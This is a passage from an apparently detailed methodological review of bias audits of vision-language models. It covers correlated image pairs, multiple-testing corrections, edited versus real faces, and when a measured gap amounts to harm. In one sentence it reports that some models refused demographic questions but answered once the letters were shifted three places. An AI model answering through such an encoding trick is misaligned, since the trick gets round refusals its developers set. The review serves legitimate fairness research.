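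*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (2024) avoids the trade-off by counting words associated with warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence separately, so an extra "skilled" doesn't change the warmth count. However, Choi and colleagues point out that counting words ignores context.

### Do the scores measure warmth and competence?

Choi and colleagues found almost no correlation between competence and sentiment (0.014) and a weak one between warmth and sentiment (0.189). They conclude that the new scores measure something that sentiment does not. But a score that measured competence badly could also have a correlation near zero.

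Human judgements are much more closely related. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) collected human ratings of 1,633 pairs of a sentence and the person or group it was about. Competence correlated at 0.67 with trust and 0.68 with sociability, the two parts of warmth in the study. On the 854 pairs that also had sentiment labels, competence correlated with sentiment at 0.61. Most of the sentences were social media posts about politicians and other contested subjects, where people who dislike someone tend to criticise everything about them. Descriptions of a chess player will be more neutral, so the correlations should be lower, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.014 is still a reason to check against human ratings.

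The words behind BASIC's scores are another reason for caution. Choi and colleagues listed the words most associated with each group, keeping only those whose embedding was close to one of the axes. The competence words for women include "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty", while those for men include "intellectual" and "responsibility". Many readers would therefore think the lists favour men on competence, although women score higher. The warmth lists include "plain", "neutral" and "fluffy", which may describe backgrounds, expressions and objects rather than anyone's intentions.

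Some of these words may also be very rare. The researchers ranked them by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a word's frequency for one group to its frequency overall. For InstructBLIP-7B, "rugged" has a value of 1.587 for blue. With three equally common colours, the maximum is about log₂ 3 = 1.585, so the word seems to have appeared only in descriptions of blue pictures, perhaps just once or twice.

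The scoring network can have biases of its own. Fraser and colleagues removed words that name a demographic group before scoring stereotypes, because the embeddings of such words can carry racial bias. Choi and colleagues don't describe such a step, so "a woman in a red shirt" and "a man in a red shirt" could get different competence scores even if the rest of the description is identical. Changing "red" to "blue" could also change the score.

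An auditor can test this without new pictures. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "person", and every clothing colour with the same word, removes the direct effect of these labels. To measure the effect of the colour word, the auditor can change only "blue" to "red" in descriptions of people in blue. If this change alone lowers the warmth score by as much as the measured gap, the gap comes from the scoring network, not the model under audit.

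Another language model can score the descriptions instead, but its scores also need checking. When Ayesh and colleagues reduced their ratings to low, neutral and high, GPT-4o matched the human label for 86% of sentences on trust but only 63% on competence. People also agreed with each other less about competence than about trust or sociability, so part of the difficulty is that competence is itself harder to judge.

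### Why pairs from one scene are not independent

The t-values in BASIC come from ordinary paired tests, which treat the 9,180 gender differences as independent, even though each scene contributes 18 of them. Subtracting one score from the other removes any effect the scene has equally on both, but not its effect on the difference between them. For example, if a seed image shows a dancer in a pose that models score as graceful only in women, that pose will probably affect most of the scene's 18 differences.

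If each scene has *m* pairs whose differences have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The table shows what this does to three of the reported t-values. A value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Correlation within a scene | Llama-11B, gender, competence | Llama-11B, blue − white, competence | Pixtral Large, blue − red, sentiment |
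|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as reported) | −35.9 | −11.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | −21.9 | −7.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | −14.5 | −5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −8.5 | −3.2 | 0.6 |

The gender and blue–white differences remain significant even if all the pairs from a scene carry the same information. The sentiment difference stops being significant at a correlation of just 0.01.

The real correlation in BASIC is unknown, but other evaluations give an idea of how much the correction can matter. Miller calculated ordinary and corrected standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The corrected error was 1.10 times the ordinary error on one reading test, 3.05 times on another, and 1.88 times on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages. The translated problems resemble one scene in many variants. These figures are for average scores rather than paired differences, so the factor for BASIC could be smaller.

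The easiest correction is to average the 18 gender differences within each scene and run the test on the 510 averages. Because every scene has the same number of pairs, this gives almost exactly the same standard error as Miller's formula for paired and grouped questions. For more complicated estimates, the auditor can resample whole scenes:

1. Draw 510 scenes at random from the 510, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
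2. Keep all 36 variants of each drawn scene and calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. The software library *evalci* (2026) has a function for this.

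Scenes of the same occupation may also resemble one another. If the claim is about occupations in general, the auditor should resample the 102 occupations instead, each with its five scenes. In the worst case, where all 90 gender pairs of an occupation carry the same information, Llama-11B's t of −35.93 would shrink to −3.8.

Resampling scenes doesn't account for every source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) argues that error estimates are too small when language models do the scoring, and that even a precise result can leave out part of what it is supposed to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. BASIC scores with fixed formulas, which removes one source of variation, but its results come from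 a single wording of the request. Repeating the audit with five other neutral requests would show how much that wording matters.

Choi and colleagues also set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to 0 where they could. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it turns a slight preference for "skilled" over "focused" into "skilled" every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the average score and even increase the variation between questions. Averaging several answers at the normal temperature is safer. In one of Miller's examples, averaging two answers per question cut the variance by a third and averaging four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

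### What 456 tests imply

For each model and score, Choi and colleagues ran 19 tests: three for colour, one for gender and 15 for race. If a model responded to none of these attributes, about one of the 19 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Eight models and three scores make 456 tests, so chance would produce about 23 significant results if no model responded to any of the attributes.

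The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for *t* from 1.96 to about 3.87. A threshold of 4 is slightly stricter, and is also roughly the threshold for an uncorrected 5% test if the standard errors should be twice as large.

| Score | Tests | Expected by chance | Significant as reported | With *t* beyond ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
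| Sentiment | 152 | 7.6 | 77 | 29 |
| Competence | 152 | 7.6 | 105 | 74 |
| Warmth | 152 | 7.6 | 106 | 62 |

The main patterns still pass the threshold. The gender gap in competence passes in seven models, and the blue–red gap passes in seven models for competence and all eight for warmth. The blue–red gap in sentiment passes in only one model, and many of the racial comparisons no longer pass.

One of the 62 warmth results is probably a copying error. Pixtral Large has a t-value of 9.23 for Indian compared with Latino people, but its other racial comparisons imply a small difference in the opposite direction. The same number appears in the model's competence results for Asian compared with Indian people.

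The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. *evalci* offers two alternatives and applies them to every comparison, including any the analyst might prefer to omit. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive, but it misses fewer real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so it suits a broad search whose findings the auditor will retest on new scenes.

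The number of significant tests is a poor measure of how biased a model is, whatever the correction, because a tiny difference between two racial groups counts as much as a large difference between men and women. Choi and colleagues use these counts to compare models. For competence, they report 12 significant tests for Llama-11B and 13 for Llama-90B, but the gender gap is 0.38 for Llama-11B and 0.21 for Llama-90B.

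A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no bias. Qwen-7B's gender effect on competence is −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.01. If the auditor had decided beforehand that effects below 0.05 were too small to matter, this would be good evidence of near-equal treatment on competence. With a standard error twice as large, the interval would extend just past −0.05 and the result would be inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument* sets such limits in advance.

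### Does colour matter more for some groups?

BASIC can also show whether clothing colour affects some groups more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. For Black and White people in blue and red, the estimate is a difference between two differences:

$$(Y_{\text{Black, blue}} - Y_{\text{Black, red}}) - (Y_{\text{White, blue}} - Y_{\text{White, red}})$$

The auditor calculates this separately for the men and the women in each scene, averages the two results, and resamples the scenes as before. Choi and colleagues tested race, gender and colour one at a time, so their tests don't show whether such interactions exist.

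A common mistake is to conclude that an effect differs between groups because it is significant in one and not in the other. In an invented example, the blue–red effect is 0.10 for Black people and 0.06 for White people, each with a standard error of 0.045. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.064, which is no evidence that colour affects the groups differently.

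Interactions also take far more data to detect. Each racial group has 1,020 blue–red pairs, so if the pairs were independent, the standard error of an interaction between two groups would be about 3.5 times that of the overall colour effect. BASIC would then have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.12. The overall blue–red effect on competence is only 0.05 to 0.19, so in many models the benchmark could miss an interaction even if the colour effect disappeared for one group. Interactions between gender and colour are easier to detect. Each gender has 3,060 pairs, so BASIC would have the same 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.07.

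Six racial groups and three colours allow 45 comparisons of this kind, but only ten are independent. It is sensible to test all ten jointly first and examine particular groups only if the joint test is significant. A mixed-effects model can do this, estimating the average effects and interactions across all the pictures while letting scenes differ at random. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a version in which each group of related questions has its own random shift, and recommends comparing it with Miller's formula because some groups may be more closely related than others.

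For image pairs, the model has to let the effects of gender, race and colour vary from scene to scene, in addition to including a single shift per scene. That shift raises or lowers all 36 scores in a scene equally, so it cancels in every difference. Without the varying effects, the model treats the pairs within a scene as independent, and its standard errors will be too small.

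## What the audits have found and how far it carries over

BASIC shows small differences in how models describe people. In two audits from 2026, models instead gave verdicts, such as who earns more or who looks more competent, and appearance often changed the answer. But the size of a gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the auditor asks the question, and comparisons with ordinary photographs give conflicting results.

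### Choosing between two faces

Chen and colleagues used FOCUS, their set of 48 photographs with ten face-only variants each, for three tasks. In the first, a model saw two variants of one photograph and had to pick who probably has the higher income, who has more education, or whom it would feel more comfortable approaching in the street for directions. Ten variants make 45 pairs per photograph, or 2,160 pairs per question. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept it only if the model chose the same person both times.

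The models tended to choose men on income and women on approachability. On income, Black women lost to almost every other group, while White men usually won. The table shows how often the preferred group won, averaged over the 45 pairings of race-gender groups. Models with no preferences would still average about 56 or 57% by chance, because each pairing has at most 48 comparisons.

| Model | Income | Education | Approachability |
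|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

These preferences are very strong, but they don't measure how differently the model rates the two people. With no option for a tie, a model that associates one face only slightly more with wealth can choose it every time.

The prompt also asked the models to imitate the snap judgements people in general might make from someone's looks, including stereotyped ones. A model that picks the White man may therefore be correctly reporting what people believe. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of describing how the two pictures were related, and at most 2.7% of the choices changed. But they kept the instruction to imitate society, so its effect is unknown. Repeating the task without that instruction would take little work and make the results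 much easier to interpret.

Overall, 19.2% of the pairs were discarded, with rates of 13.4% for income, 9.4% for education and 35.0% for approachability. Refusals caused 87% of the losses, and inconsistent choices caused the rest. Men and women were equally likely to remain, but on approachability the share that remained differed by about 11% between racial groups. If a model refuses mainly when its answer would look prejudiced, the remaining pairs will understate its preference.

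### Judging one face at a time

In the second task, Chen and colleagues showed the model one picture and had it choose a salary band from six options or an education level from four. They instructed it to rely only on the person's appearance and didn't mention stereotypes. They also tested DeepSeek-VL2 on this task, but it gave nearly the same answer every time, so its small gaps are not evidence of fairness.

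The other four models put men in higher salary bands than women, with the largest gap in GPT-5, and mostly put White people above the other racial groups. GPT-5 rated women higher on education, although it had tended to choose men when comparing two faces. The pictures were the same, so the reversal must come from the task. Either the comparison itself or the instruction to imitate society could explain it.

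The average gaps in this task are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues resampled the photographs within each occupation to see how much the results depended on the particular pictures. Across four models and two questions, the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in one of eight cases for gender and four of eight for race. In the forced choices, by contrast, it excluded zero in 11 of 12 cases for gender and 10 of 12 for race. The agreement between models makes a male advantage in salary plausible, but most of the individual gaps could be due to the choice of photographs.

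They also report that the divergence between the groups' answers was above zero in all eight cases. This adds little, because a divergence can't be negative and chance differences alone make it positive.

### Recommending a salary

The third task is closest to a real decision. The model acts as a hiring manager, reads an occupation and a short biography, sees a portrait and recommends a salary. For each occupation, Chen and colleagues paired each of 50 biographies with all 80 portraits, giving 24,000 cases in total. Because every group gets the same biographies, differences in qualifications can't explain a salary gap between groups.

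In the results for Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini, the race gaps were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much less for people who were not White. In other occupations, the gaps were smaller or went the other way. Gender gaps were usually smaller than race gaps, but could also be large for chief executives.

The chief-executive result is less certain than its size suggests. A few recommendations of several million dollars can change an average substantially. Chen and colleagues found a significant race gap for chief executives with Llama (*p* = 0.019) but not with GPT-5 (0.133) or Gemini (0.478). Llama's recommendations differed significantly by race in all six occupations, while Gemini's did so for cooks, nurses and teachers, and GPT-5's only for doctors. For gender, three of the 18 tests were significant.

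Even these tests are probably too optimistic. They treat each combination of biography and photograph as a separate unit, which gives 400 units per occupation from only eight photographs. If the editor gave one variant a warmer smile, it could affect all 50 recommendations made with that picture.

### Which visible features matter most

FOCUS changes only race and gender. In *StylisticBias* (2026), Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues tested a much wider range of features. They used Google's Imagen 4 to generate 500 faces, all with a neutral expression and a white background. An instruction editor then made about 50 versions of each face, each with a single change such as a beard, glasses or a different style of dress, for a total of about 25,000 pictures.

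Six open models judged 15,726 of these pictures, which cover 34 of the changes. Each model made 25 choices between a favourable and an unfavourable word, such as "competent" or "incompetent". The researchers asked each question 12 times, varying the order and the random seed, and calculated the share of favourable answers. The effect of a change is this share for the edited picture minus the share for the original. The table gives some of the averages in percentage points.

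| Change | Young people | Middle-aged people | Elderly people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or evening wear | +8.3 | +12.8 | +17.1 |
| Casual clothes | +2.1 | +5.4 | +9.7 |
| Streetwear | −6.7 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| Worn or distressed clothes | −17.4 | −17.3 | −14.8 |
| Full beard (men only) | +6.9 | +7.3 | +9.2 |
| Red lipstick (women only) | +7.1 | +7.0 | +5.9 |
| Messy hair | −5.5 | −6.5 | −6.6 |
| Acne | −6.5 | −5.4 | −3.8 |

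Style of dress moved the judgements most. About 15 of the 34 changes account for nearly 80% of the total shift, calculated by adding the average shifts and ignoring their signs. Those 15 are 44% of the changes, so the shifts are less concentrated than the 80% figure makes them sound. That figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided each kind of feature, since nine of the 34 changes are styles of dress.

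The clothing results have a more serious problem. The editor switched to a full-body view to show the clothes, while the originals show only the head and shoulders. Kolli and colleagues warn readers about this difference, which also affects their conclusion that clothing matters more for older people. Formal wear raises the score by 17.1 points for elderly people and 8.3 for young people, but casual clothes show a similar pattern. The difference between formal and casual wear, both in full-body view, is 7.4 points for elderly people and 6.2 for young people. Most of the apparent effect of age therefore comes from something the clothing pictures share, possibly a smaller face that makes wrinkles harder to see.

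The prompt for the clothing pictures doesn't mention body type either, so the editor may have drawn a slimmer body than the original face suggested. A full-body picture of each person in plain clothes would be a better baseline.

Kolli and colleagues also compared the original faces by age, body type, ethnicity and gender. The standard deviation of the groups' average scores was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the models' scores for men and women differed by about six percentage points on average.

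These comparisons use different generated people, so they are less controlled than the edits. The ranking also depends on the categories, which run from young to elderly and from thin to obese. Ethnicity still made a significant difference in 67% of the judgements, averaged over the six models, so the ranking doesn't show that race is unimportant.

The results also depend on which judgements an audit covers. The average shift was 24 points towards "stylish" and 11 points towards "wealthy", but close to zero for honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness. It is hardly a bias to call someone in evening wear stylish, but it could be one to judge someone incompetent because their clothes are worn.

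None of this confirms BASIC's finding that models describe people in red as more competent than people in blue, because Kolli and colleagues varied the style of clothes without separately varying their colour. Style and colour may be confounded in both audits, since an editing model may draw business clothes mostly in dark colours, and a red shirt may look less formal than a blue one. Testing the same garments in several colours would separate the two effects.

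### Matched faces against ordinary photographs

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs from Google Images for *VisBias*, ten for each combination of five races, two genders and seven occupations. The photographs aren't matched for clothing, pose or room. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini their salary and education questions about both sets of images and measured how far each group's answers diverged from everyone's. The published values exceed 1, the maximum for this divergence, so Chen and colleagues must have scaled them up, and only their relative sizes matter here.

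| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For salary, every group diverges more on the ordinary photographs than on FOCUS. For education, the same is true of both genders and of White and Asian people, but Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people diverge more on FOCUS.

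Chen and colleagues take the larger gaps on VisBias as a sign of confounding. On this reading, Gemini reacts partly to suits, kitchens and lighting that happen to differ between the groups, and editing only the face removes that error. The models' explanations give this some support. Chen and colleagues asked for a short reason with each answer, and 57% of the reasons for salary and 65% of those for education referred to the context. These reasons may be rationalisations, though, as Desai and colleagues suspect of the ones they collected.

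Alternatively, the control may remove part of the bias. If people from one group more often submit photographs taken at home, a model that gives lower scores to photographs with home backgrounds will disadvantage that group in use. An audit that gives everyone the same office background can't detect this.

Both readings can be right, because they answer different questions. FOCUS estimates the effect of changing only the face, while VisBias measures the whole difference between the groups' pictures. An employer needs the FOCUS estimate to learn why a model treats two applicants differently, and the VisBias measure to learn who will lose out. But VisBias is a poor guide even to who will lose out unless applicants' photographs resemble search results whose captions state a race, gender and occupation.

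The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to control. They show different people and share only five occupations. VisBias also has basketball players and firefighters, while FOCUS has teachers. In FOCUS, all ten groups come from the same 48 photographs, which reduces chance differences between the groups. The published comparison covers one model and gives no margins of error.

Editing the faces in the VisBias photographs would be a fairer test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model guesses $12,000 less for Black people than for White people in the original photographs, but only $4,000 less when only the face changes. About a third of the gap would then come from the face, and the rest from other differences between the photographs.

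Ordinary photographs can show smaller gaps between groups than generated images do. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely CLIP associated faces with words for warmth, competence and similar traits. The study used 18,000 generated faces, with controlled changes in race, gender, age, smile, lighting and head position, and about 53,000 real photographs from two collections. The race-gender groups were clearly separate on the generated faces, with Black women often at the extremes, but the groups overlapped on the real photographs and these patterns were "no longer apparent".

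A likely reason is that expression and lighting vary freely in real photographs. On the generated faces, changing the smile moved CLIP's scores more than changing the age did, and changing the lighting moved them about as much as changing the age. This variation can hide a difference between groups as well as create one. However, six common bias measures gave similar results on the generated and real faces, so real photographs may obscure the detailed pattern without changing the overall score much.

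### From the edit to the attribute

Four steps separate these results from a claim that a model harms people, and each needs its own evidence. The first is to show that the gaps come from race, gender or dress, and not from something else in the edited pictures. A gap in FOCUS is evidence about race as read from a face only if the editor changed nothing else that matters. In the earlier checks, facial expressions sometimes changed too, and some gaps reversed direction with a second editor.

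Kolli and colleagues reviewed 90% of their pictures by hand, and 98% of those met their criteria. This suggests that visible faults were rare, but such a review can't reveal a problem in the design, such as the full-body view. The best evidence for this step is a gap that persists across several independent edits of each person, made by different editors, with side effects measured separately for each group.

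### From generated faces to real ones

FOCUS keeps the real rooms and clothes, but a diffusion editor generated every face. Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VIGNETTE*, come close to directly testing whether this matters. They showed five models pairs of people cooking or programming and asked whom to choose for a related job, first with real photographs and then with generated pictures. They calculated how often the models chose members of each of ten race-gender groups, and these rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points on average between the real and generated pictures.

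This agreement looks too good, because in 76 of the 100 comparisons the two percentages are identical apart from rounding, although the pictures were different and the models' answers included some randomness. The answer options named each person's group, so the models may have answered mostly from the text rather than the pictures. The tables may also contain mistakes. One figure for GPT-5.2, 3.75%, doesn't fit the fractions in the rest of its column and is probably a misprint for 43.75%. The largest mismatch, 50 percentage points, is for LLaVA 1.6, which chose Black people for half of the cooking jobs with real photographs and for none with generated ones.

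Another experiment suggests that real and generated pictures are not interchangeable. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), models saw a few example pictures with captions before captioning a new one. Replacing the real examples with generated ones reduced the measured gender bias and hardly changed the quality of the captions. The experiment didn't replace the pictures under test, so it doesn't show whether doing that would raise or lower the bias an audit measures.

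A convincing test of whether these findings carry over to real people would need new photographs. An auditor could photograph twenty volunteers from each group in the same room, clothes and pose, ask a model the same questions about each photograph, and compare the gaps between groups in its answers with the gaps from edited versions of the same photographs. The volunteers would differ in more than race and gender, but with enough of them those other differences should mostly average out.

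### From a forced answer to a real decision

The reversal in GPT-5's education judgements is already a reason for caution about this step, since the same pictures gave opposite gender gaps in two tasks. Raj and colleagues found similar conflicts between their tasks. Models often attached unfavourable traits to Black, Moroccan and Nepali people but frequently chose them for jobs. They rated Germans and Greeks as capable but rarely chose them. A stereotype score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the choices directly.

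Forced questions can also produce answers that a model would not normally give. In VisBias, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused multiple-choice questions about people's income, education, politics and religion, but answered them when Huang and colleagues shifted every letter three places along the alphabet. These answers can reveal associations in the models, but few employers will encode their questions this way.

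A real decision also involves more information, some of which Chen and colleagues' salary task supplies through biographies, and a particular rule for using it. The rule affects how much a small gap matters. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants have scores that follow bell curves with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If the employer interviews the top 10% of all applicants, about 11.7% of the favoured group will get an interview, compared with 8.3% of the other. If the employer rejects only the few lowest-scoring applicants, nearly everyone in both groups will get through.

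The best evidence comes from testing the actual system, with its own prompts, documents and cut-offs, and changing only the picture. Running the same test on several models would also show whether models with large gaps on a benchmark have large gaps in the system's decisions. The auditor has to repeat the test when the model changes. For example, Kolli and colleagues found that appearance affected Gemma 4 less than Gemma 3, with shifts about 42% smaller for judgements of wealth, education and looks.

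### From a gap to a harm

Even a gap in a real decision is a harm only if it makes someone worse off, which depends on how the decision is used. The preference for asking a woman for directions is harmless in a travel app, but it could hurt men if a security company used the same judgement to decide whom to stop.

A model can also do harm without showing a gap between groups. GPT-4V labelled people in the VisBias photographs as Christian whatever their ethnic background. An audit of differences between groups would score the model well, even though it would mislabel every Muslim and Hindu. LLaVA's answers varied with ethnicity, which an audit would report as bias, although some of them may have been more accurate. The sensible response is to decline to guess a stranger's religion, and the gap between groups doesn't measure whether a model does so.

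To establish harm, an auditor needs to know what happened to people: who got an interview, what salary they received, and whether a human reviewer corrected the model. The auditor should compare this with what would have happened without the model. If an employer's managers already offer women 8% less than men, switching to a model that offers women 3% less could reduce the harm, even though the model would fail a bias audit.
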